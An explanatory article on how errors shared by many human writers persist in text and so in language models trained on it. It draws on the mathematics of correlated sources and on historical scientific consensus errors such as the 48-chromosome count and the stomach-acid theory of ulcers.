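# Systematic collective error in human-generated data and its effect on machine learning from human text

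## Random error, shared error and learning from text

Systematic collective error is a mistake that many people make in the same way, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. It affects language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. When writers make separate mistakes in different directions, the right answer will usually still appear in a large body of text more often than any single wrong one. But when they share a mistake, the wrong answer is more common than the right one, and adding more text of the same kind does not help.

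One example is the claim that bacteria in the human body outnumber human cells by ten to one. NIH (2012), the US medical research agency, included that ratio in the press release for its Human Microbiome Project, which involved some 200 scientists. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, looked for the measurements behind it. Every paper on gut bacteria that gave a reference for its number led back to a one-sentence estimate from the 1970s, which multiplied 10¹¹ bacteria per gram of gut contents by one litre of gut. But bacteria reach that density only in the colon, which holds about 0.4 litres. The revised count is 3.8 × 10¹³ bacteria and 3.0 × 10¹³ human cells, or roughly 1.3 to one. Years later, *All That Glitters Ain’t Gold*, a review of myths about the gut, still had to correct the old figure.

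The original estimate was a fair order-of-magnitude guess, and the problem came from repeating it. A language model cannot count bacteria. It learns only from text, where a hundred sentences derived from one calculation produce the same word frequencies as a hundred separate measurements would. Text written since 2016 also contains the correction, so a current model can learn from both versions, but an error that nobody has noticed yet appears in the text without a correction.

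### Random error, shared error and error correlation

Random errors differ from source to source, so they tend to cancel when many sources are averaged. A shared error is the same mistake made by many sources, and averaging does not remove it. Most real collections of sources contain both kinds, so it helps to have a number that describes the mix.

Suppose two sources each get 40% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 16% of questions (0.4 × 0.4). Error correlation, written ρ, measures the excess over that figure, on a scale where 0 means no excess and 1 means that the two are wrong on exactly the same questions. With a ρ of 0.1, both sources are wrong on 18.4% of questions.

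People can make the same error without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that people who vote in secret have independent errors, because they may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked under the same distracting conditions. Oxford University Press' *Scientific Urban Legend*, an essay that accompanies a textbook on perception, describes a shared error that came from a book. In 1942 the psychologist Edwin Boring apparently misread a 1901 study of taste thresholds, and textbooks went on to teach that people taste sweetness at the tip of the tongue and bitterness at the back. Students who repeated the demonstration in class could not find the pattern, and one group concluded that they "must have done the experiment wrong." Each of them had made an independent observation, but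 observations dismissed in this way are unlikely to reach the written record.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of people dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows.

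If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when each of n voters is right with probability p > ½, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), so it shrinks exponentially as the group grows. But if each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it less accurate.

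Capable people probably don't do worse than a coin over all the questions they face, but they easily can on particular questions, because the evidence itself may mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials with lying witnesses who seem honest. For example, the evidence might point the right way on three-quarters of questions, where each person is right with probability 70%, and the wrong way on the rest, where each is right with probability 30%. Overall, each person is right 60% of the time, as in the favourable case above. But the majority of a very large group will be right on only 75% of questions and almost always wrong on the other 25%. (The error correlation between any two members is 0.125.) The encyclopedia states the general result that as the group grows, its accuracy approaches, but cannot exceed, the probability that the evidence favours the truth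 plus half the probability that the evidence is neutral.

### Why averaging stops helping

The same ceiling appears when sources give numerical estimates, and there the algebra is short. Let each source's error have variance σ² (the usual measure of spread), and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average of n errors, add up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by n². The result is

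σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The random part, (1 − ρ)/n, goes to zero as the number of sources grows. The other term, ρ, doesn't depend on n, so the variance is at least ρσ² however many sources there are.

The average of m independent sources has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the average of n correlated sources gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the number of independent sources that would give the same variance. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1, averaging any number of correlated sources reduces variance no more than averaging ten independent ones.

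| Number of sources | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such bounds for estimates with normally distributed errors and noted that they tend to be low. If anything, the formula understates the error in the average, because correlation reflects only errors that vary from question to question. A constant offset, such as every source guessing 20% too high every time, carries over fully into the average but does not affect ρ.

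For votes that are simply right or wrong, σ² is p(1 − p). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the formula in that form to explain why adding AI agents to a vote need not make the result reliable. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) approximates the majority's accuracy by putting the effective number of voters into Condorcet's theorem. By this approximation, with ρ = 0.1, the 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time, down from 98% when their errors were independent. Adding voters without limit raises this only to about 74%. The drop comes entirely from an increase, from 16% to 18.4%, in how often two voters are both wrong.

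*Cognitive Cells* notes, however, that wrong answers to open-ended questions can scatter over many alternatives, so the correct answer may get the most votes even when only a minority gives it. This helps when errors are random, but not when people share an error, because their wrong answers are then all the same.

Real correlations can be far above 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Human annotators did better, and Kohli estimated that a panel of ten was worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset. However,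 Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so the human estimate reflects only departures from the majority, and any mistake that most annotators shared counted as the right answer. Detecting those shared mistakes requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the sources being judged.

### What a language model learns from text

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a large body of text. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a text from the training material and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this as estimating a distribution, meaning that the model comes to approximate how often different texts occur.

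Suppose that 90% of the passages that give a ratio of bacteria to human cells put it at ten to one, and 10% put it at about one to one, the true ratio. A model gets the best possible score on those passages by assigning the two continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%. It would get the worst score by assigning 100% to the true ratio, because that would rule out what most of the passages contain. The formula for the score does not include whether a continuation is true. Kalai and colleagues think it so evident that models at this stage can replicate factual errors in their training text that they offer no formal proof.

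A model learns which continuations follow which openings, so it can learn both an error and its correction. It may repeat the error at a different rate after an opening written like a recent microbiology paper than after one written like a health magazine article.

Pretraining alone teaches a model to reproduce the proportions of writers who give each answer, rather than to take a majority vote among them. Lowering the sampling temperature moves the model toward a majority vote by making it choose its most probable answer more often, and raising the temperature does the opposite. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they total 1. The model in the example answers "ten to one" 90% of the time at T = 1 and about 99% of the time at T = 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

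Lowering the temperature therefore reduces random error but makes shared error worse. If 60% of writers give the right answer and the rest split evenly among ten different wrong ones, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the model's accuracy from 60% to about 96%. (This simplifies by treating each answer as a single piece of text.) If instead 60% of writers share one wrong answer and 40% give the right one, the same change lowers accuracy from 40% to about 31%, and accuracy approaches zero as the temperature does. Raising the temperature doesn't make separate models err more independently, either. When Kohli raised it from 0 to 0.5, the average error correlation among the nine judges barely changed, from 0.391 to 0.393.

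A model fresh from pretraining is also not much use for answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes off topic with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers deal with this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. The examples in that material often have labels, which are answers, decisions or ratings that the model learns to reproduce.

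Lambert distinguishes several kinds of such training. Instruction fine-tuning uses examples of requests with suitable responses, and mostly teaches format. In training on human ratings, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert thinks this stage largely concerns style and hard-to-quantify preferences. A newer method rewards correct answers in areas where a program can check them, such as mathematics and code.

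Only checkable rewards add information that does not depend on what people believe. Ratings add the raters' beliefs, which can still be an improvement. Kalai and colleagues note that training after the first stage reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This would be expected wherever the raters, or whoever wrote their instructions, are more accurate than the average web page. Where they share a mistake, they are likely to prefer answers that repeat it.

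### Disinformation, values and invention

Several other things can make a model's output false or objectionable, and they call for different remedies. One is deliberate disinformation, whose author knows it is false, whereas NIH believed what it wrote about bacteria. The frequency of a false claim is not enough on its own to tell whether it was planted or sincere, and a planted claim becomes a shared error once people believe and repeat it. But investigators can look for the author of disinformation, while a sincere error may have no culprit to find.

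It is harder to say whether a group can be in error about values. Condorcet's theorem assumes that some fact makes one answer correct, whatever the group decides, and calling an answer an error assumes the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that judgements of taste may have no such fact behind them, and that philosophers dispute whether moral judgements do. A collection of text that mostly favours one side of a question of taste may therefore be unrepresentative without being wrong. Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether a parliament should spend more on health, for example, depends partly on what the money would achieve, and people can share an error about that.

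Models also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. They prove that such errors would arise even from error-free training text. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should invent answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. *Innovation* (2026) discusses an earlier version of the result, which applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match the frequencies of what they predict. Such a model must invent facts at a rate close to the probability of encountering a fact absent from its training text.

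Invented answers therefore cluster on rare facts and tend to change from one attempt to the next, whereas inherited errors concern things people wrote about often and come out the same each time. This contrast is useful but imperfect, because several models can give the same wrong answer without having learned it from people. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and models from Meta and Anthropic did no better. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way the models process text, which is in multi-letter chunks rather than individual letters.

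## Scientific communities that agreed on something false

The figure of ten bacteria per human cell lasted for decades because people repeated it without counting again. But scientists have also agreed on wrong answers that they checked many times. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists who counted human chromosomes kept getting 48, when the correct number is 46.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

Late 19th-century estimates of the human chromosome number ranged from 16 to 38. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* traces the later figure of 48 to 1912, when Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 chromosomes in cells from the testis and 48 in cells from the ovary. In 1921 Theophilus Painter found the Y chromosome, which earlier observers had missed, and concluded that both sexes have 48. Painter noted in 1923 that the best cells showed only 46, but over the next 33 years researchers reported 48 in at least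 40 studies. The Science History Institute's podcast *The Disappearing Spoon* describes Painter counting the tangled strands repeatedly before making an educated guess, which then appeared in textbooks for decades.

Growing cells in culture didn't at first correct the mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes. According to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*, Tao-Chiuh Hsu counted chromosomes in cultured cells from human embryos in 1952 and found 48 in all four skin cells and in 91 of 124 spleen cells. He counted 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells. During this work he also discovered by accident that a dilute salt solution spreads the chromosomes apart, which makes them much easier to count.

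In *The Chromosome Number of Man*, Tjio and Levan (1956) improved on Hsu's method. They cut the cells' time in the dilute solution to a minute or two, to keep the chromosomes' outlines sharp, and added a drug that holds dividing cells at the stage where the chromosomes are visible. They found 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 lung cells from four embryos. Even then, they declined to say that humans have 46 until someone had carefully rechecked the cells that give rise to sperm.

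They also reported that three colleagues had suspended a study of human liver cells the previous spring because they couldn't find all 48 chromosomes and kept counting 46. Tjio and Levan thought that one of Hsu's own photographs, reproduced in a 1953 book, fitted 46 better than 48, as did many other published photographs.

The sensible practice of ignoring cells with low chromosome counts may have helped the incorrect count of 48 persist. Tjio and Levan ignored such cells because they looked damaged and had probably lost chromosomes. But to someone who expects 48, a cell with 46 also seems to have lost two.

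### The electron's charge

In 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron, which he found by timing charged oil drops as they moved through air. According to APS Physics, his error bar was 0.2%. The value was about 0.6% too low, because Millikan used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

Richard Feynman later made the sequel famous. In a passage that SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes, Feynman describes each new value as a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right one. He thought that experimenters who got a number well above Millikan's looked for something wrong with it, while those who got a number close to Millikan's "didn't look so hard." SciPython collected the published values, which make it possible to check the story. These are the measurements, without the review articles:

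| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913, 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030, 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 | 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.0002 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 | 0.0010 |
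| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 | 0.0017 |
| Since 2019 | Fixed by definition | | 1.6022 | |

The values stayed at Millikan's figure until 1928 and had passed the modern one by 1931, rather than climbing slowly. The method had changed. Physicists now measured the wavelengths of X-rays, used them to find the spacing of atoms in a crystal, and calculated the charge from that spacing, which did not require the viscosity of air. Reviews caught up quickly. Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of physical constants, gave the charge as 1.5911 in 1929 and 1.6021 in 1936.

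Wadlund's result is the best evidence for Feynman's explanation. He used a different method from Millikan but got almost the same value, which is more than four times its stated uncertainty below the modern one. But this is only one experiment, and SciPython's list is incomplete. We also can't tell from published values which results people threw away. Millikan certainly threw some away. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports that his laboratory notebook shows him dropping a few measurements only because the charge was too far from what he expected. Feynman was probably right that physicists scrutinise unwelcome results harder, but the electron's charge is a poor example of it.

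### Error bars that were too small

Measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s and early 1940s agreed on a value that was too low. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes a large experiment in California that gave 299,774 km/s in 1935. Three more measurements by a different method, published between 1937 and 1941, fell between 299,771 and 299,776 km/s. In 1942 Birge recommended 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. The true speed is about 17 km/s higher, a difference of roughly four times his stated uncertainty.

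Looking back on the episode in 1957, Birge noted that six investigators using four methods had produced eight results, which agreed with one another about twice as well as their error bars implied. All the methods had systematic errors, but nobody would expect those errors to have the same direction and roughly the same size. Birge's explanation was that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value searches for faults in the apparatus until the result comes close to that value, and then stops searching.

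Isaac points out that Birge contributed to the problem by separating the 1935 experiment's "good" observations from its "bad" ones to obtain an uncertainty of 6 km/s. The full data give an uncertainty of 13.3 km/s, which would have made the eventual correction unremarkable.

Some of the first people to notice the error were engineers working on Oboe, a radar system the British used to guide bombers during the Second World War. They found systematic discrepancies that largely went away when they used a higher speed of light. Physicists then confirmed a higher value with microwaves, light and radar between 1947 and 1950.

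In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from an old one, as Hammitt and Shlyakhter explain in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999). If the old error bars had been right, this "surprise index" would have been about 2%, but it was between about 10% and 40%. Jeng adds that the reported speeds of light tended to cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away.

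Jeng also describes the one quantity in the study whose error bars were not too small, the ratio between the theoretical ohm and the ohm kept by the US standards bureau. The experimenters knew in advance that this ratio should equal one if every calibration was correct. The published results lay so close to one that, given their error bars, there was only a 1 in 200 chance of such tight agreement.

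Peer pressure is only part of the explanation. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) finds a similar history in measurements of Hubble's constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, and attributes it mostly to systematic errors that astronomers had not yet discovered.

### Ulcers and bacteria

For much of the 20th century, doctors blamed acid, often together with stress, for peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, that turned out to be the main cause.

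Šešelja and Straßer observe in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that many histories treat 1954 as a turning point for the hypothesis. That year, the prominent American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining. His staining method was unsuitable for spiral bacteria such as *H. pylori*. On this account, his mistake led the field to abandon a good hypothesis.

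In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked how much attention researchers still gave to bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and just one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The search missed work in other languages, and perhaps some papers mislabelled in the database, but the difference between 145 and four is too large for these omissions to matter much.

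Doctors had reasons to think that acid caused ulcers. Earlier supporters of the bacterial theory had named the wrong microbes, and other laboratories couldn't reproduce their results. One supporter, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils and advised surgeons to remove it there. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could produce ulcers by itself, and that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved them. So the acid theory, though wrong, came with a treatment that worked, which must have made it hard to doubt. Researchers kept seeing bacteria in stomachs, before and after Palmer's paper, but thought they were there by accident or because of the ulcer.

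*The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010) tells the familiar version of what happened next, in which Marshall fought a medical elite that refused to listen. He did meet real resistance, and Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot." Some historians reply that doctors changed their minds fairly quickly, and the dates partly support them. Marshall began working with Warren in 1981, and by 1994 an NIH panel was recommending antibiotics for ulcers. In between, researchers had to culture the organism, link it to the disease and show that killing it helped patients. *Delayed gratification*, in the Journal of Young Investigators, also notes that microbiologists started looking for the bacteria as soon as they heard Marshall speak in Brussels, while many gastroenterologists scoffed.

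Doctors took thirteen years to reject the accepted cause of a common disease after new evidence appeared, which is reasonably quick. However, hardly anyone had looked for such evidence in the nearly four decades before 1981.

### Genes for depression

The largest and most recent false literature among these cases linked depression to specific genes. Twin studies suggest that about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression is genetic. In the 1990s researchers began testing "candidate genes", chosen because they seemed relevant to the biology of depression. The favourite was 5-HTTLPR, a variant in a gene that affects how the brain handles serotonin. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short form of this variant. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review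 of the illness and its genetics, counts over 1,500 studies of variants in more than 200 candidate genes.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most for depression, each in at least ten papers. They registered their main analyses in advance and used data on 621,214 people, many times more than any earlier study of candidate genes. For 16 of the genes, most papers had examined one particular variant. The team tested these variants against several measures of depression, alone and in combination with childhood abuse, later trauma and poverty.

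None of the combinations passed the team's threshold for significance. One of the 16 variants, in a gene called COMT, passed by itself, and each copy changed scores for current severity by 1.7%. The team had run 128 tests of single variants at a threshold of about 0.003, so chance alone would produce 0.4 such results on average. Another gene, DRD2, was associated with depression in one large sample but not in the other. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

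Supporters of candidate genes had argued that big studies miss real effects because they measure depression crudely. Border and colleagues' simulations showed that even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been decided at random, they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to find. The same data clearly showed that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66. "We are not saying that depression is not heritable at all," Matthew Keller, the senior author, said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019). Keller thinks that very many variants each contribute a tiny amount.

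This field never agreed as completely as the chromosome counters did, since critics had objected from early on. Its error also arose differently. A small study of a gene with no effect will sometimes show one by chance. These random errors ought to cancel across many studies, but they can become a shared error if journals mostly publish the positive results.

### What the existing publications could have revealed

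The candidate-gene error was the easiest to find without new data. A 2011 review of 103 gene-environment studies in psychiatry found a median sample of 345 people. In these studies, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were. By 2018 geneticists knew that even the strongest single variant they had found for depression would take about 34,100 people to detect reliably, roughly a hundred times that median. A reader could have worked out from these figures that most of the positive results were probably false. Pooling the published results would have helped much less, because negative studies were missing from them.

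Anyone could have recounted the chromosomes in the published photographs. A recount might have raised serious doubt, but it took better preparations to settle the number. The ulcer case is similar. Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper. A careful reader could have seen that Palmer's negative result was weak, but showing that bacteria cause ulcers required new experiments.

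The measurements of physical constants offered fewer clues. Until the X-ray work, the published values of the electron's charge gave no sign of a problem. After 1931 a reader could see that two methods disagreed, but couldn't immediately tell which was wrong. The only clue in the published values for the speed of light was that they agreed too well. A statistician might have inferred from this that the results weren't independent, but couldn't have worked out whether the true speed was higher or lower.

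Counting the papers' conclusions would have given the wrong answer in nearly all of these cases. The useful evidence was in the sample sizes, the remarks about staining, and Painter's comment on the best cells. A language model's training data also includes such details, but they are rare compared with the conclusions, and text-only training data leaves out the photographs.

### Why famous errors do not give a rate

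These cases prove that capable scientists can share an error for decades, but they don't show how often this happens, because we only know about the errors that somebody discovered. Five known errors could mean that there were five and people found them all, or that there were 500 and people found one in a hundred.

The selection also makes the listed errors unrepresentative. A mistake that colleagues correct within a year rarely becomes famous, and one that nobody has corrected can't be on the list, so we can infer little about how long a typical shared error lasts from the 33 years in which biologists accepted that humans have 48 chromosomes. The list also favours questions that better instruments eventually settled. Other questions may need a new way to check them, as several long-standing mathematical conjectures did until AI systems disproved them in 2026.

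Radomski and colleagues think a whole field rarely abandons the better theory too early. Their other prominent examples are Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift. They argue that a field more often stays divided, which results in a controversy. That sounds plausible, but they too can only count the cases that were discovered.

A fair estimate would need a set of claims that nobody had chosen for being wrong. The closest is the data set in Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), which contains 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, with at least five independent measurements of each. Bailey compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity. If the stated uncertainties were accurate and errors were normally distributed, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five standard deviations. The actual figure was 2.0% in medical research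 and 7.8% for seven fundamental physical constants. It was 12% when separate laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. This fits Bailey's suggestion that expectations normally keep some outlying results from being published, although those laboratories also did different kinds of work.

This is good evidence that scientists understate their uncertainty, but it doesn't measure how often they share an error, because Bailey's method detects a problem only when two measurements disagree. It would not have flagged the speed-of-light results from 1935 to 1941, because they agreed with each other. Bailey also found that measurements in physics agree better when they come from around the same time, which suggests that shared expectations or shared methods are common there. To measure how often the agreed answer is wrong, researchers would have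 to draw accepted claims at random and compare each with the truth, which isn't yet known for many claims.

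## How groups of capable people come to share an error

Experiments have shown several ways that capable people can come to agree on something false. They may influence one another, so that one person's mistake spreads to the whole group. They may also make the same mistake without any contact, because their minds work alike or because they all saw the same misleading evidence. Both routes can produce many documents that agree, but they differ in how strongly the errors are correlated and in whether asking a different group of people would help.

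### Information cascades

In an information cascade, one person after another copies earlier choices and sets aside their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

In their model, people choose one after another between two options, one of which is right. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right option with probability p greater than one half. Everyone can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

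Suppose that people choose in turn between A and B, each seeing the earlier choices and a private signal that is correct with probability p = 2/3. The first person follows their own signal. The second does too, if we assume that people follow their own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced. So the first two choices reveal the first two signals. If both were A, the third person knows of two signals for A. A private signal for B would cancel only one of them and leave odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A, so the third person chooses A either way. The fourth person realises this, learns nothing from the third choice, and faces the same calculation, as does everyone after them, so a thousand people can end up choosing A because of two signals.

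The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they conflict, and the third person is in the same position as the first. The group therefore has a one in five chance (1/9 divided by 5/9) of eventually settling on the wrong answer, and a larger group does no better. If 101 people instead pooled their signals and took the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

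Bikhchandani and his co-authors assumed that people flip a coin when the evidence is balanced. This makes early choices less informative and raises the share of groups that go wrong to two in seven when each person's signal is right two-thirds of the time. If each signal is right with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade is p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). Even when signals are right 90% of the time, about 6% of groups settle on the wrong answer.

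Joining a cascade makes sense for each individual. In the example above, someone who relies only on their own signal is right 67% of the time, while someone who joins a cascade is right 80% of the time. Later people are worse off, because they never learn what evidence the copiers had. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who hears that another journal has already rejected a paper. The referee should reasonably mark the paper down, but if they reject it too, a third referee may take the two rejections for independent judgements.

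A cascade is also easy to break, because so little evidence supports it. After two people have chosen A, a single published observation in favour of B is enough for the next person whose private signal favours B to choose B. If people could see one another's evidence as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary signals would overturn any mistake.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea with two urns. Each participant saw a private draw from one of the urns, then announced in turn which urn they thought it came from, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made copying rational. The sequences were short, so the experiment doesn't show how long a wrong cascade would last among people who occasionally trust their own evidence when they shouldn't. Hung and Plott (2001), in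 *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and also found substantial cascades when people were rewarded for agreeing with others, as they are in some official proceedings.

People can also copy one another's carelessness. In *Collectively Jumping to Conclusions*, Sulik, Efferson and McKay (2021) let participants see how much data others gathered before deciding. This strengthened the tendency to decide on too little evidence and made costly wrong decisions more common. The cascade model leaves this out because everyone in it receives a signal without having to gather data.

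### Conformity and private doubt

People in a cascade follow others because they think the others know something. But people may also go along with a group to avoid standing out. *A normative theory of luck* points out that either motive can make the beliefs people express differ from the ones they hold.

In Solomon Asch's well-known experiments from the 1950s, each participant said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. The other six to eight people in the room were actors, and on some rounds they gave a wrong answer before the participant spoke. On those rounds, the 123 participants answered wrongly 36.8% of the time.

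In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus, placing each among five actors. Almost nobody made a mistake when the actors were right. When the actors were wrong, participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time on average, ranging from 10% to 47% across the six tasks. In a second group, which earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, the average was 25%. Scores on a short intelligence test made no significant difference.

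The strength of the effect varies. Franzen and Mader cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%, and *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* mentions mixed results from a study that used a more ambiguous task than comparing lines. The effect of money is also uncertain. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment in which paying for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The experiment had only 90 participants, but the result is plausible, because someone who badly wants the right answer and can't work it out has a good reason to listen to others.

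It is hard to tell how many of Asch's participants believed the wrong answers they gave. Researchers have tried to find out by letting some participants answer in private, on the theory that those who only want to fit in will then tell the truth. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that this comparison is flawed because being the only person in the room who answers privately seems odd, and that may change how people behave.

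When people say things they don't believe, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately doubt a claim but think the others accept it. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers doubt a theory, but 50 of the doubters write as if they accepted it. Anyone reading the group's papers would count 90 supporters and 10 critics. The 50 would get the same impression, which would give them even less reason to voice their doubts. The papers would badly misrepresent the group's opinion, even though none of the doubters had changed their minds.

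Something similar can happen in a laboratory. The three biologists suspended their study of liver cells because they kept counting 46 chromosomes instead of the accepted 48. They may have doubted themselves more than the accepted count, but the effect on readers was the same. Other people who were finding 46 couldn't know that anyone else had found it too.

People's stated political opinions also shift toward the group's. Franzen and Mader asked participants whether trade unions in Switzerland should have more power. 72% said yes when the actors said yes, and 29% said yes when the actors said no. Across five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. This suggests that a statement made in front of a group is weak evidence of what the speaker thinks. The gap is not an error rate, because these questions have no correct answer.

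### Estimates that converge without improving

Asch's actors gave wrong answers on purpose, but Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied groups in which everyone was trying to be right. They put 144 students from ETH Zürich, a leading technical university, into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times, in separate cubicles, and earned money only for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the average of the group's answers, all of the answers, or none of them.

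The students who saw other people's answers revised their own to be much more similar, but the group's collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident as their answers converged. Because the range of answers had narrowed, the truth tended to lie near its edge. An outsider who took the agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

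An identity that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem helps to explain this. If x̄ is the average of the estimates xᵢ, and θ is the truth, then

(x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of a crowd's average answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose two people guess 2 and 6 when the right answer is 8. Their average is 4, with a squared error of 16, while their individual squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. If both then move to 4, the average individual squared error falls from 20 to 16, but the crowd's squared error stays at 16.

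The difference between individual and collective accuracy explains some of the disagreement between studies. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the result from Zürich as surprising, because earlier research had found that feedback improves accuracy. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that when people judged proportions in groups of six and saw one another's answers, their median error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a 100-point scale over three rounds. But that figure measures individual error, which can fall as people move towards the group's average, even if the average doesn't improve.

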